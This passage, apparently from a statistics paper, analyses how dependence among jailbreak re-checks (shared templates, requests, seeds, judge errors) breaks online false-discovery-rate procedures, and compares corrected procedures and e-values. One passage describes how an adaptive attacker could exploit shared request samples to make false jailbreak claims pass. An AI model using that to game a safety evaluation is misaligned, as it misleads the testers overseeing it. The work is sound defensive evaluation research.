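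Procedures for dependent p-values can't fix this, because even those that allow arbitrary dependence assume that each null p-value is valid on its own. Lowering the test levels only delays the failure. A tester who draws enough responses will see a flag rate near 40%, and the p-value will fall below any fixed level.

The tester does not know in advance which templates the judge misreads, so to the tester the false passes are dependent, since one makes others from the same template more likely. Correcting for the judge's average error rate is not enough. If the judge misreads one template in twenty at a rate of 40% and makes no other mistakes, this correction raises the null rate only from 0.1 to 0.118, far below the 0.4 needed for the affected template.

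Judge errors vary by type of attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested twelve attacks on eight models but excluded one attack from the numerical results because of a limitation in the automated evaluator. They also found that language-model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* attributes part of the problem to attacks that distort the target's output, making it unlike the harmful responses that judges learned to recognize. Its human labelers considered only 1,437 of 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful.

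A second judge may well make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors on multiple-choice questions are substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models, though answering these questions is a different task from judging jailbreaks.

### When one result determines the next

Validity given the past fails most clearly when two null variants share all their data. Suppose their p-values are the same number P, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and the tester uses level 0.05 for both. Before any testing, each variant has a 5% chance of passing. But if the first passes, P must be at most 0.05, so the second passes with probability 1, and if the first fails, the second fails too. The second variant's average chance of passing is still 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 5%, so checking either p-value alone would not reveal the problem.

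LORD++ makes the consequences of a shared template worse, because its levels rise after a claim. Suppose that α = 0.1, w0 = 0.05 and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), and that 50 null variants share the same p-value, P. The first level is 0.025. If P is above 0.025, the levels fall and no variant produces a false claim. If P is at or below 0.025, the first claim raises the second level to 0.033 and the second claim raises the third level to 0.0625, so all 50 variants produce false claims. The expected number of false claims is 0.025 × 50 = 1.25, and the expected value of max(R, 1) is 0.975 + 1.25 = 2.225. The mFDR is therefore 56%, although the procedure is meant to keep it at 10%. The ordinary FDR is only 2.5%, because all the false claims occur in one campaign out of forty.

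Most shared data does less damage. In an example from Zrnic and colleagues, a researcher uses one measurement to test whether an average is below zero and then whether it is zero or above. The two p-values add up to 1. If the first test at level 0.05 does not lead to a claim, its p-value is above 0.05, so the second p-value is below 0.95. When the true average is exactly zero, this only raises the second test's chance of passing at level 0.05 from 5% to 5.3%. The proofs still do not apply, because they require the bound to hold after every possible history.

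### What dependence does to a single campaign

Suppose a campaign tests 20 null templates with 50 variants each, all at level 0.05, and each variant has exactly a 5% chance of passing. On average, 50 of the 1,000 variants pass falsely, whether or not the results are independent. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the number of false passes is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7, so about 95% of campaigns have between 36 and 64 false passes.

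If all 50 variants of a template pass or fail together, the standard deviation becomes 50 × √(20 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 49, nearly as large as the average. The table also shows how the list changes if the campaign reports 100 real jailbreaks from other templates.

| Null templates that pass | Share of campaigns | False claims | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 50 | 33% |
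| 2 | 18.9% | 100 | 50% |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 150 or more | 60% or more |

If results were independent, the FDR would be 33%, and between about 25% and 40% of the list would be false in nearly every campaign. With full dependence, the FDR would fall to 27%, so a team that looked only at the FDR would prefer this case, even though at least half the list would be false in about a quarter of campaigns.

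The FDR is an average over repetitions of a campaign that a developer may run only once. When errors are independent, they largely average out over a long list of claims, so the list's false share is likely to be close to the FDR. When 50 variants of a template all share the same outcome, adding more variants of that template does not bring the false share any closer to the FDR. A campaign with no false claims is also weak evidence that the tests are strict enough, since more than a third of these campaigns have none even though the level is far too lenient.

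Partial dependence falls between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same template and m is the number of variants per template, the variance of the total grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of tests by this factor gives an effective sample size, the number of independent tests with the same relative uncertainty. For 1,000 tests in groups of 50:

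| ρ | Design effect | Standard deviation of false passes | Effective number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 17 | 169 |
| 0.22 | 11.8 | 24 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 35 | 39 |
| 1 | 50 | 49 | 20 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the standard deviation, because each template has so many variants. The row for 0.22 uses the correlation from the shared-request example but applies it only within templates. If all 20 templates used the same requests, the correlation would extend across the whole campaign and the standard deviation would be even higher.

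### How strongly attack outcomes cluster

The strongest evidence concerns requests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attack succeeded on Vicuna-7B, and 50% on Llama 2-7B, which refuses more readily. These percentages are on the log-odds scale of their statistical model, so they are too high to use as ρ in the design effect. For Vicuna, the statistical model predicts that request difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.487 between the yes-or-no results for two safeguards. In groups of 50, that correlation would still give a design effect of about 25.

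Most of this clustering probably reflects real similarities in whether attacks work, since some requests are easier than others. It would not make re-checks dependent if each re-check used fresh responses to its own prompt. But it shows how much could go wrong if a tester averaged each template's results over the same few requests.

Templates also differ in strength, but the template alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested small models on 1,212 prompts, each placing one of 300 requests in one of 91 templates. They drew 20 responses to each prompt and estimated an effect for each template and each request. After they subtracted both effects, models built from the same pretraining run still agreed far more closely than models from separate runs on the same data. Particular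 pairings of template and request therefore seem to have stable success rates of their own, so a jailbreak claim can be true for one variant of a template and false for another that carries a different request.

The best template also changes between models. The most successful template was the same in 67% of pairs of models that differed only in their safety training run, but in 27% of pairs that came from different pretraining runs on the same data. These models have at most a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests estimating ρ on the target under test instead of borrowing it from another model.

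A target can also respond to a template's form. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. One of several possible explanations Maple and colleagues suggest is that the models detected features of the jailbreak and refused regardless of the request inside it. If so, nearly all variants of a familiar template would have success rates close to zero.

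Similarity of wording is a poor guide to whether attacks are dependent. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that accept images, includes two kinds of attack whose text is almost 100% similar because every prompt uses the same instructions, while the harmful request is in the image. Conversely, *AutoRed* (2025) reports that attack generators based on templates or fixed alterations tend to produce prompts that differ in form but mean much the same thing.

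Comparing which requests each variant breaks is more informative. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "union coverage" as the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack breaks. If every variant succeeded on the same requests, union coverage would equal the best variant's success rate. A much higher value means the variants succeed on different requests, although some of the gap may be due to chance if each variant gets only one try.

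Published evaluations rarely include enough detail for a reader to estimate clustering. Kaur examined nine public disclosures from AI developers and found none that described the dependence among results. The Claude 2 disclosure, for example, reports harmful behavior on four of 328 prompts. The developer sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response or estimate how strongly responses to the same prompt agree.

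### Estimating the correlation within a template

A simple estimate of ρ compares pairs of variants. Let p be the share of all variants that pass, and q the share of same-template pairs in which both pass. Then

ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

If 5% of variants pass and both variants pass in 2% of pairs that share a template, the within-template correlation ρ is (0.02 − 0.0025)/0.0475 ≈ 0.37. With 50 variants per template, the design effect is about 19, so 1,000 results carry roughly as much information as 53 independent ones.

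This estimate works for judging the uncertainty of a campaign's overall pass rate. It can greatly overstate the dependence among null p-values, however, because it also picks up similarity in whether attacks from the same template are real jailbreaks. Fifty real jailbreaks from one template will all tend to pass, even if the tester re-checks each one independently.

Repeating the re-checks can separate the two. The tester checks every candidate in two rounds, with new requests, seeds and days in the second. For two candidates, there are then two covariances to compare:

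1. The covariance between their observed success rates in the same round includes both similar truths and shared chance.
2. The covariance between one candidate's rate in the first round and the other's in the second includes only similar truths.
3. The difference estimates the shared chance.

In the earlier example with eight shared requests, every template has θ = 0.1, so the covariance between rounds is zero. Within a round, the covariance is 0.005, or 44% of the variance of one template's observed success rate. The correlation between pass-or-fail results was lower, at 0.22, because reducing a success rate to a pass or a fail discards information. A real estimate would need many candidates and several rounds to be at all precise.

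One response per prompt is not enough for this kind of comparison. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compared three targets on the same harmful requests. With one response from each, the targets disagreed on 64% of requests, but randomly swapping responses among the targets still produced disagreement on 54%. The real differences were much easier to see when the researchers collected five responses and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. The targets then disagreed on 81% of requests, compared with 29% by chance.

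Repetition doesn't reveal a judge's systematic mistakes, because a judge that misreads a template will misread it in both rounds, and the error will look like real similarity. Finding such errors requires human labels for each template. Chang and colleagues used human labels to check whether repeated judge errors could explain why models from the same pretraining run seemed so alike. On 1,200 responses, the correlation between such models was higher than for other pairs by 0.203 with the judge's labels and by 0.156 with human labels. The judge may therefore have exaggerated the effect, but most of it remained with human labels.

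A larger campaign can estimate several sources of variation with a mixed-effects model, which gives each group its own adjustment to the log-odds of success. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) fitted such a model with separate adjustments for 363 prompts and 18 human raters, so that a strict rater would not make a prompt look safer than it was. A re-checking team could do the same for templates, requests and testing days. The request and day adjustments would capture shared chance variation, but the template adjustment would still combine the template's real strength with judge error.

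If the team only needs the uncertainty of an overall rate, it can use a clustered standard error. Let s_i be 1 if variant i passes and 0 if it fails, and let s̄ be the average over n variants. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains, the formula adds a term for pairs in the same cluster:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

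where the sum covers every ordered pair of different variants from the same template. Suppose all 50 variants of one null template pass and the other 950 variants fail. The observed rate is 5%, the ordinary standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the clustered one is 4.9. The software library *evalci* (2026) takes another approach to the same problem: it repeatedly draws whole clusters at random and measures how much the result varies.

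Both methods can fail with few templates. If all variants of a template pass or fail together, 36% of campaigns with 20 null templates have no passes, which makes their clustered standard error zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as a standard minimum and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have a true rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals based on clustered standard errors fail in small samples, and favors a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. Kaur recommends the similar beta-binomial model, in which the clusters' success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the correlation within a cluster is 1/(a + b + 1). Kaur also advises against putting the effective sample size into an exact binomial formula,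 because it is usually a fraction and not a count of real trials.

A tester can make a rough estimate of the effective number of candidates from how the attacks are built, before any results are available. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists the components of each candidate and ignores those that all candidates share. The similarity of two candidates is the number of remaining components they share, divided by the number that appear in either. For n candidates of equal weight, the effective number is n² divided by the sum of the entries in the similarity table, including a 1 for each candidate paired with itself. If every pair has similarity ρ, this equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is n divided by the design effect. But the overlap in components is only a guess at the correlation between outcomes, and it can't show whether two re-checks share a sample of requests or a day on which the filter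 failed.

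## Procedures for dependent p-values and how they compare

In the earlier example of 50 null variants with one shared p-value, LORD++ had a marginal FDR of 56% but an ordinary FDR of 2.5%. A longer campaign can also push the ordinary FDR far above the limit. Suppose an attacker submits one jailbreak that always passes, then 50 null variants of another template, and repeats this 20 times with new templates. As before, the 50 variants of each template share one p-value, which is uniform between 0 and 1.

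With α = 0.1, w0 = 0.05 and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), LORD++ tests the first variant after each real jailbreak at a level of 0.033 in the first round and about 0.05 in later rounds. If that variant is declared a jailbreak, so are the other 49. About 36% of campaigns end with no false claims. In the rest, at least 71% of the claimed jailbreaks are false. The FDR is about 49%, nearly five times the 10% limit.

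The FDR here depends heavily on the sequence γ. With the slower sequence that testers usually choose for LORD++, the first variant after a claim is tested at a level of about 0.006, and the FDR is roughly 8% after 20 rounds and about 17% after 100.

Several procedures have proofs that cover dependent p-values. Those that assume less about the dependence find fewer real jailbreaks.

### Positive dependence: LOND as it stands

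P-values are positively dependent if a larger null p-value never makes smaller values of the others more likely. The exact condition is positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). The duplicated p-values above meet it. The p-values in the earlier example, where the tester tries every template on the same eight requests, also meet it because every template tends to succeed more often when the sample has more vulnerable requests.

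Zrnic and colleagues prove that LOND controls the FDR under positive dependence without any correction. When null p-values are not valid given the past, one might be small mainly in campaigns with few earlier claims, where each false claim adds more to the false discovery proportion. Under positive dependence, a small null p-value instead tends to come with small earlier p-values, and so with more earlier claims. Candidate t's expected contribution to the false discovery proportion therefore stays at or below αγ_t.

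In the stream of 20 real jailbreaks and 1,000 null variants, LOND's FDR is below 1%, but its test is much stricter than LORD++'s. By the twentieth real jailbreak, if there have been no false claims, LOND requires a p-value of about 0.000002, while LORD++ requires about 0.00006.

The theorem covers the FDR but not the marginal FDR. If every campaign consists of a single block of 50 duplicated null variants, LOND makes false claims in 5% of campaigns, so the FDR is 5%. But each campaign with false claims contains several of them, which raises the marginal FDR to about 27%.

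Grandhi, Guo and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *False Discovery Rate Control in Ordered Sequential Testing* that positive dependence is necessary only between a null candidate and the ones before it. They also propose a "fallback" procedure that carries a test's level over to the next test after each claim, which would favor long runs of real jailbreaks from one template. The proof for this procedure requires the tester to fix the order and number of tests in advance, so the procedure does not suit an attacker that chooses its next prompt after seeing the last verdict. The guarantee holds at any point fixed beforehand, but not at one chosen because the results look good.

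### Known local dependence: conflict sets

When dependence is local, as with a temporary filter failure, the tester often knows which re-checks might be related. Zrnic and colleagues assign each candidate a conflict set of earlier tests that may be related to it or have not finished. When the procedure sets a candidate's level, it ignores any claims in the conflict set.

For LORD++, this works as follows:

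1. The tester spends the initial wealth w0 according to the sequence γ, as usual.
2. A claim earns no reward while it is in the conflict set of the next candidate.
3. Once the claim leaves the conflict set, its reward becomes available, and the tester starts spending it from the next candidate onward.

The levels therefore satisfy

(α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t) / max(claims outside the conflict set, 1) ≤ α.

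The level for candidate t depends only on results that are unrelated to its p-value, so a null candidate still passes with probability at most α_t. By the earlier argument for LORD++, the marginal FDR is therefore at most α. This bound also holds if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop, provided the decision uses only claims outside the conflict set and the campaign has a maximum length.

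In the 20-round stream, each null template forms a block of conflicting tests. The first variant is still tested at a level of about 0.05, but if it passes, the second is tested at about 0.017 instead of 0.067. The marginal FDR is about 9%, within the 10% limit.

SAFFRON needs one more precaution because related p-values may be small together by chance, and it normally deducts nothing from its error budget for a p-value below its cutoff λ. The modified version makes a deduction for every test in the conflict set, whatever its p-value, and restores the amount later if the p-value was below λ.

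Ignoring related claims reduces power when a template is real. If a campaign opens with 50 real variants of one template, the fiftieth is tested at a level of 0.00002 with a conflict set and about 0.1 without one. In simulations by Zrnic and colleagues, power fell as blocks grew longer. The rewards from a template's variants arrive all at once when the next template begins. If ten of the 50 variants pass, the first candidate of the next template is tested at a level of 0.475 with this γ, or about 0.05 with the slower sequence. A tester who uses conflict sets therefore has good reason to choose the slower sequence.

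Related work on the family-wise error rate wastes less of the significance level. *ADDIS-Graphs for online error control with application to platform trials* (2023) describes a method that takes the level that would otherwise be lost to a conflict and reassigns it to later tests outside the conflict set.

### Local dependence that is also positive

Fisher (2022), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence*, strengthens the guarantee from the marginal FDR to the FDR. The proof requires each null p-value to be valid, and positively dependent on the other p-values, given the information used to set its level. It also requires that lowering any p-value never reduces the total number of claims, which LORD and SAFFRON ensure by design. The result also covers some stopping rules, such as ending the campaign after a preset number of claims.

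The first condition, validity given the past, is strict. Suppose a null p-value is at most u with probability exactly u, for every u between 0 and 1. Validity given the past requires this probability to be at most u after every possible history. The probabilities average to u across histories, so each must equal u, which makes the p-value independent of the history. Fisher proves a general version for continuous p-values. If they are valid given the past, then either they are independent of the information that sets their levels or a strictly more powerful p-value exists.

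Re-checks often have some slack because most null prompts have success rates below θ0. With θ0 = 0.1 and eight responses, three successes give a p-value of 0.038. A prompt with θ = 0.02 gets three or more successes only 0.04% of the time, so some histories could make this about 90 times more likely without breaking the condition. A prompt whose success rate is exactly θ0 has no such slack.

### A template that keeps returning

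Conflict sets work best when all the candidates from a template arrive consecutively. Suppose template A supplies candidates 1 to 50, other templates supply the next 950, and A then supplies candidate 1,001. If the tester uses the same request sample for A every time, candidate 1,001 may be related to the first 50.

Zrnic and colleagues do not allow a test to leave the conflict set and return later. In their notation, if candidate t may be related to the previous L_t tests, then L_{t+1} can be at most L_t + 1. Candidate 51 comes from a new template, so L_51 = 0 and L_1001 is at most 950. The conflict set of candidate 1,001 therefore goes back no further than candidate 51 and excludes all of A's earlier tests.

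Adding those 50 tests back at candidate 1,001 would not solve the problem, because their claims have already raised the levels for candidates from other templates and so affected which of them passed. A level for candidate 1,001 based on those later claims would still depend on A's first results.

To keep the guarantee, the tester could hold back the rewards from A's claims until A can no longer return. Claims from other templates need not wait. But an attacker that keeps a library of templates may return to any of them. If the tester can never rule out a template's return, it never receives any rewards, and LORD++ behaves like alpha-spending.

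Fisher's version lets the tester set levels in any order. When a template first appears, the tester would set aside part of the remaining budget for all its variants, including those that arrive later. For example, suppose α = 0.1, the tester has made ten claims, and the levels assigned so far add up to 0.6. The remaining budget is 10 × 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the tester commits a tenth of it to a new template with 50 variants, each variant gets a level of 0.04/50 = 0.0008. Fisher's formula divides the amount set aside equally, so the tester has to know in advance how many variants will arrive.

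It is simpler to draw new requests, seeds and testing days whenever a template returns, which makes the new re-checks independent of the old ones. LOND does not need this precaution if the dependence is positive, because its proof holds however far apart the related tests are.

### Arbitrary dependence: the harmonic correction

If the tester can't say anything about how the p-values are related, LOND needs stricter levels:

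α_t = αγ_t (R(t − 1) + 1) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t).

The divisor, the harmonic number, is about 5.2 at the hundredth candidate and 7.5 at the thousandth. Zrnic and colleagues prove that this version controls the FDR under any dependence among the p-values, provided each null p-value is valid on its own.

The third candidate shows where the divisor comes from. Let c = αγ_3. Without a correction, the level is c after no claims, 2c after one and 3c after two. In the worst case, the p-value is below c only when there have been no claims, between c and 2c only when there has been one, and between 2c and 3c only when there have been two. Each case has probability c and produces a false claim. The three cases add at most 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to the false discovery proportion, so the expected contribution can reach c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 1.83c, instead of the intended c. Dividing the level by 1.83 corrects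 for this.

A real campaign is unlikely to produce this pattern, in which null p-values are smallest when there have been the fewest claims. Still, protecting against it makes the significance threshold stricter for every candidate.

Alpha-spending, with levels αγ_t, needs no such correction. The corrected LOND has a higher level only if the number of earlier claims plus one exceeds the harmonic number:

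| Candidate | Harmonic number | Earlier claims needed to beat alpha-spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 9 |

Alpha-spending would therefore work better for a campaign expected to find only a handful of real jailbreaks, and corrected LOND for one expected to find dozens.

The harmonic divisor is one case of a general form described by Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026) in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*. In the general form, a "reshaping function" β replaces the factor (R(t − 1) + 1) divided by the harmonic number. Before seeing the results, the tester must choose weights on the positive numbers that add up to 1, and β(r) is the sum of x times its weight over all x up to r. Putting all the weight on 1 gives alpha-spending, while weights proportional to 1/x, for x from 1 to t, give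 the harmonic correction. A tester could also put half the weight on 1 and half on 10. The level would then be half that of alpha-spending for the first nine claims and 5.5 times that of alpha-spending afterward.

Xu and colleagues also improve the corrected LOND. Their versions make every discovery the original makes, and sometimes more. One takes computing time proportional to t² for the t-th decision, while a faster one takes time proportional to log t. Both rely on e-values.

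### The adjusted LORD

Javanmard and Montanari also proposed a version of LORD for arbitrary dependence. It sets α_t = ξ_t W, where W is the wealth just after the most recent claim and ξ_t is a fixed sequence. If the initial wealth is no larger than the reward b0 for each claim, the sequence must satisfy

Σ ξ_j (1 + log j) ≤ α/b0.

Unlike the sequence in ordinary LORD, ξ_t does not restart after a claim, so it keeps shrinking whatever the tester finds.

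Robertson and Wason used ξ_j proportional to 1/(j log³ j), with α = 0.05 and a reward of 0.025 per claim. At the thousandth candidate, ξ_t is about 0.0000008. A tester who had made 40 claims by then would have a wealth of about 1, so the test level would also be about 0.0000008. That is less than half the 0.0000019 that alpha-spending gives with the usual sequence. The tester would need about 90 claims by then to match it.

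Knowing the maximum number of candidates helps. For a campaign of 100, the tester can use the same ξ throughout. The first level is then about 0.0001, compared with 0.0005 for a Bonferroni correction, and the adjusted LORD level rises above the Bonferroni level after about four claims.

### Which assumption each kind of sharing meets

Whether a proof applies depends on what the re-checks share. The table covers the main cases from the previous section.

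| What the re-checks share | Assumption it probably meets | Procedure with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| One request sample for all templates | Positive, if the same requests are easy for every template | LOND |
| A request sample for each group of related templates | Local, if the group does not return | LORD++ or SAFFRON with conflict sets |
| A small set of requests divided among templates | Arbitrary, because one template's easy requests leave fewer for the others | Corrected LOND or alpha-spending |
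| Random seeds within one template | Local, but not necessarily positive | LORD++ or SAFFRON with conflict sets |
| Testing days on which a filter may fail | Positive and local, if each p-value is valid on its own | LORD++ or SAFFRON with conflict sets |
| A judge that misreads one template | None, because the p-values are invalid | None |

The condition in the first row may fail. Chang and colleagues found that particular pairings of template and request have stable success rates of their own. If requests that work well with one template tend to fail with another, a sample that happens to raise the first template's success rate will tend to lower the second's, making the dependence partly negative.

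An attacker that sees the verdicts creates a more serious problem. When templates share a sample of requests, the attacker's choice of the next candidate can make a null p-value invalid, which can't happen when each test uses fresh requests and responses. In the earlier example with eight shared requests, a null template passes 3.8% of the time. If one null template has just passed, the sample probably contains many vulnerable requests, and another null template tested on it passes about 25% of the time. An attacker that submits more templates after each success and gives up after each failure would therefore submit null templates mostly when they are more likely to pass. If it also learned which requests the tester used, it could write a template that works only on those eight.

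None of the procedures in the table protects against this, because they all require each null p-value to be valid for the candidate the attacker chose. The tester can avoid the problem by drawing new requests for each candidate, or by having the attacker commit to a whole batch of templates before it sees any of that batch's results and then drawing a new sample of requests for the next batch.

### The 2018 comparison

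Robertson and Wason tested how the procedures behave when their assumptions fail. They simulated 50, 100 or 1,000 hypotheses with normally distributed test statistics and set α to 0.05. They gave each statistic a random sign, so any two had a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. The share of real effects ranged from 1% to 100%, and they tried three distributions for the size of those effects. Each setting had between 10,000 and 200,000 runs.

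LOND and three versions of LORD, including LORD++, kept the FDR below 5% in every setting, although their proofs do not cover this mixture of positive and negative correlations. SAFFRON's FDR exceeded 5% only in the setting with two-sided tests, which count large deviations in either direction as evidence. In that setting, with 100 hypotheses, its FDR was slightly above 5% when between 5% and 35% of the effects were real. With 1,000 hypotheses, its FDR was above 5% whenever fewer than half of the effects were real, and reached about 8% when about 5% were real.

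The procedures proven to control the FDR under arbitrary dependence kept it close to zero in most settings, but they lost much of their power. When real effects had a constant size and made up fewer than 40% of 50 hypotheses, or fewer than 25% of 100, a Bonferroni correction based on the known number of tests found more of them than the adjusted LORD or the corrected LOND. When the maximum number of tests was unknown, the adjusted LORD did worse than alpha-spending at every share of real effects. These results fit the arithmetic above, since short campaigns rarely produce enough claims to make up for the correction.

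Robertson and Wason also simulated a medical trial that compares 25 treatments with one control group, with α = 0.1. The correlations are all positive, and this is the closest analogy to testing many templates on one request sample. Every procedure, including SAFFRON, stayed below the limit except uncorrected testing. LOND found the most real effects among the online procedures designed for independent tests. Bonferroni did better than LORD and SAFFRON when fewer than a quarter of the treatments worked, and always did better than the versions adjusted for arbitrary dependence.

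The ranking differed for the long list of mouse-gene p-values, where LOND made 2,905 discoveries, about a third as many as LORD++. SAFFRON made 11,705, fewer than in the later review, probably because the two papers spread its budget differently over time. Robertson and Wason warn that SAFFRON's high count may partly reflect an inflated FDR.

In their review, Robertson and colleagues describe LORD++ as empirically robust to positive dependence but not to arbitrary dependence, and SAFFRON and ADDIS as not robust to dependence. They describe LOND as provably valid under positive dependence but substantially less powerful. They also report that a later study of platform trials found no inflation for LORD++, SAFFRON or ADDIS. They recommend working out the correlations from the design where possible, estimating them otherwise, and simulating the planned campaign.

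### How far the simulations apply to templates

The dependence in the 2018 simulations is realistically strong for at least one kind of sharing. For two null tests at level 0.05, a correlation of 0.5 between normal statistics gives a correlation of about 0.20 between the pass-or-fail results, close to the 0.22 in the example with eight shared requests. Reused seeds can push the correlation close to 1, which the simulations did not test.

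The random signs make the one-sided results less relevant. In these simulations, each statistic combines a part shared by all the tests with a part of its own. Suppose the shared part is two standard deviations above its average. About 98% of one-sided p-values are then below 0.5 among null tests with a positive sign, compared with about 2% among those with a negative sign. Overall, half are below 0.5, as they would be if the tests were independent. SAFFRON estimates how many hypotheses are null from the share of p-values above 0.5, so the signs hide the error that the shared part would otherwise cause in this estimate.

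In a two-sided test, the signs do not matter. With the same shared part, only about 15% of null p-values exceed 0.5, so SAFFRON counts less than a third as many null tests as it should. About 5% of null p-values are also below 0.01, instead of the usual 1%. This supports Robertson and Wason's explanation that SAFFRON treats correlated null results as real effects.

Jailbreak re-checks are one-sided, and the results of related templates usually move in the same direction. The shared part of those results would then leave only 2% of null p-values above 0.5 and put about 10% below 0.01. SAFFRON could therefore exceed its limit by more than the simulations found, unless the tester uses conflict sets. The medical trial, which also had one-sided tests with positive correlations, showed no inflation, but it had only 25 tests, and SAFFRON's problem grew with the number of tests.

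The order of the tests matters for LORD++. The 2018 simulations spread the correlation evenly over the whole list, whereas an attacker submits related prompts one after another. LORD++ raises its test levels most just after a claim, and if that claim is false, the next candidate is likely to share the error. Its FDR therefore reached 49% in the example at the start of this section, though it showed no inflation in any of the simulations.

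Fisher's simulations come closer to this structure. They used 500 normal statistics in blocks of up to 50, with correlations of 0.3 or 0.6 inside each block and none between blocks. LORD and SAFFRON set their levels using only earlier blocks, and both kept the FDR below the limit in every setting. This supports using conflict sets for templates, but it does not show what happens if the tester misplaces the boundaries between blocks.

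Re-checks also produce counts, not normally distributed measurements. With eight responses and θ0 = 0.1, a test at level 0.025 has a true error rate of at most 0.5%, because the p-value can take only a few values. Most null prompts also have success rates well below θ0. Both facts make false claims rarer than in the simulations, where each null hypothesis was exactly true, and may offset some of the extra risk from blocks. No published simulation seems to have combined binomial counts, blocks of variants and an attacker that responds to verdicts. A tester could run such a simulation with the planned number of responses and an estimate of the correlation from repeated re-checks.

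### Limiting the chance of a mostly false list

When tests are correlated, the share of false discoveries in a list can be far from the FDR. Robertson and Wason therefore suggest that it may be more meaningful to control the false discovery exceedance, which is the probability that this share exceeds a chosen value.

SupLORD limits the probability that the false share of claims ever reaches a chosen level during the campaign. A tester could require, for instance, at most a 5% chance that the share ever reaches 20%. This is hard to achieve early in a campaign, because if the first claim is false, the share is already 100%. The tester can therefore choose the number of claims after which the guarantee begins, and starting later gives more power.

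The proof of supLORD's guarantee requires null p-values to be valid given the past. Under this condition, each null candidate passes with probability at most its test level, whatever came before, which keeps the number of false claims from far exceeding the sum of the levels. Duplicated p-values remove this protection. In the 20-round stream, one unlucky null template produces 50 false claims under LORD++, while the levels for its 50 variants add up to less than 5. The review notes that it is unclear how robust supLORD is when the condition fails, so it may not protect against the occasional lists full of false claims that templates' shared errors produce.

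A weaker bound holds without that condition. The false discovery proportion is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it is at least x is at most the FDR divided by x. If the corrected LOND controls the FDR at 5%, at most 10% of campaigns end with a list that is at least half false, however the p-values are related. One of the improved versions by Xu and colleagues controls the expected value of the largest false share the list reaches during a campaign. With that version at the same 5% level, the list becomes at least half false at some point in at most 10% of campaigns.

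## Controlling false claims with e-values under any dependence

The harmonic correction protects LOND against a worst case in which null p-values are smallest when there have been the fewest claims. A tester who measures evidence with e-values can drop the correction. Xu and Ramdas prove this for e-LOND, a procedure that keeps LOND's original levels,

α_t = αγ_t (R(t − 1) + 1),

and reports candidate t if its e-value E_t is at least 1/α_t. The FDR stays at or below α however the e-values are related. The tester therefore doesn't need to know which candidates share a template, and a template can return at any time without upsetting the proof.

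### An average takes the place of independence

The proof follows one null candidate t through the campaign:

1. As in LOND's own proof, a false claim at candidate t adds at most 1/(R(t − 1) + 1) to the false discovery proportion.
2. The tester reports it only if α_t E_t is at least 1. The amount added is therefore never more than α_t E_t/(R(t − 1) + 1).
3. The level α_t contains the factor R(t − 1) + 1, which cancels and leaves αγ_t E_t.
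4. A null e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected contribution is at most αγ_t. These amounts sum to at most α.

The cancellation in step 3 removes the number of earlier claims from the e-LOND proof. Only E_t remains, and its average is the same whatever else it is related to. The proof for LOND with p-values has to account for how likely a small p-value is after each possible number of claims, so it needs either a correction or an assumption about dependence.

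The third candidate also shows why e-values don't need the harmonic correction. Let c = αγ_3, and let q0, q1 and q2 be the probabilities that the tester falsely reports the candidate after zero, one and two earlier claims. Its expected contribution to the false discovery proportion is at most q0 + q1/2 + q2/3. With a p-value, all three probabilities can equal c, which makes this bound 1.83c. But an e-value must be at least 1/c for a report in the first case, 1/(2c) in the second and 1/(3c) in the third, so its expected value is at least (q0 + q1/2 + q2/3)/c. Since that expected value can't exceed 1, the contribution can't exceed c.

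Xu and Ramdas also construct a stream of null e-values for which the FDR comes arbitrarily close to α. In each campaign, at most one e-value is above zero, and it is exactly large enough to pass. The levels used until the first claim therefore can't be improved, though the levels after a claim can be.

### The largest false share at any time

The first three steps hold in every campaign, before anyone takes an average. After T candidates,

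FDP(T) ≤ α × (the sum of γ_t E_t over the null candidates so far).

The right-hand side never falls as candidates arrive, so it also bounds the largest false share the list has had at any point. In *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2026) use an argument of this kind to prove that e-LOND keeps the expected largest share, which they call SupFDR, at or below α over an endless stream. They prove the same for harmonic-corrected LOND.

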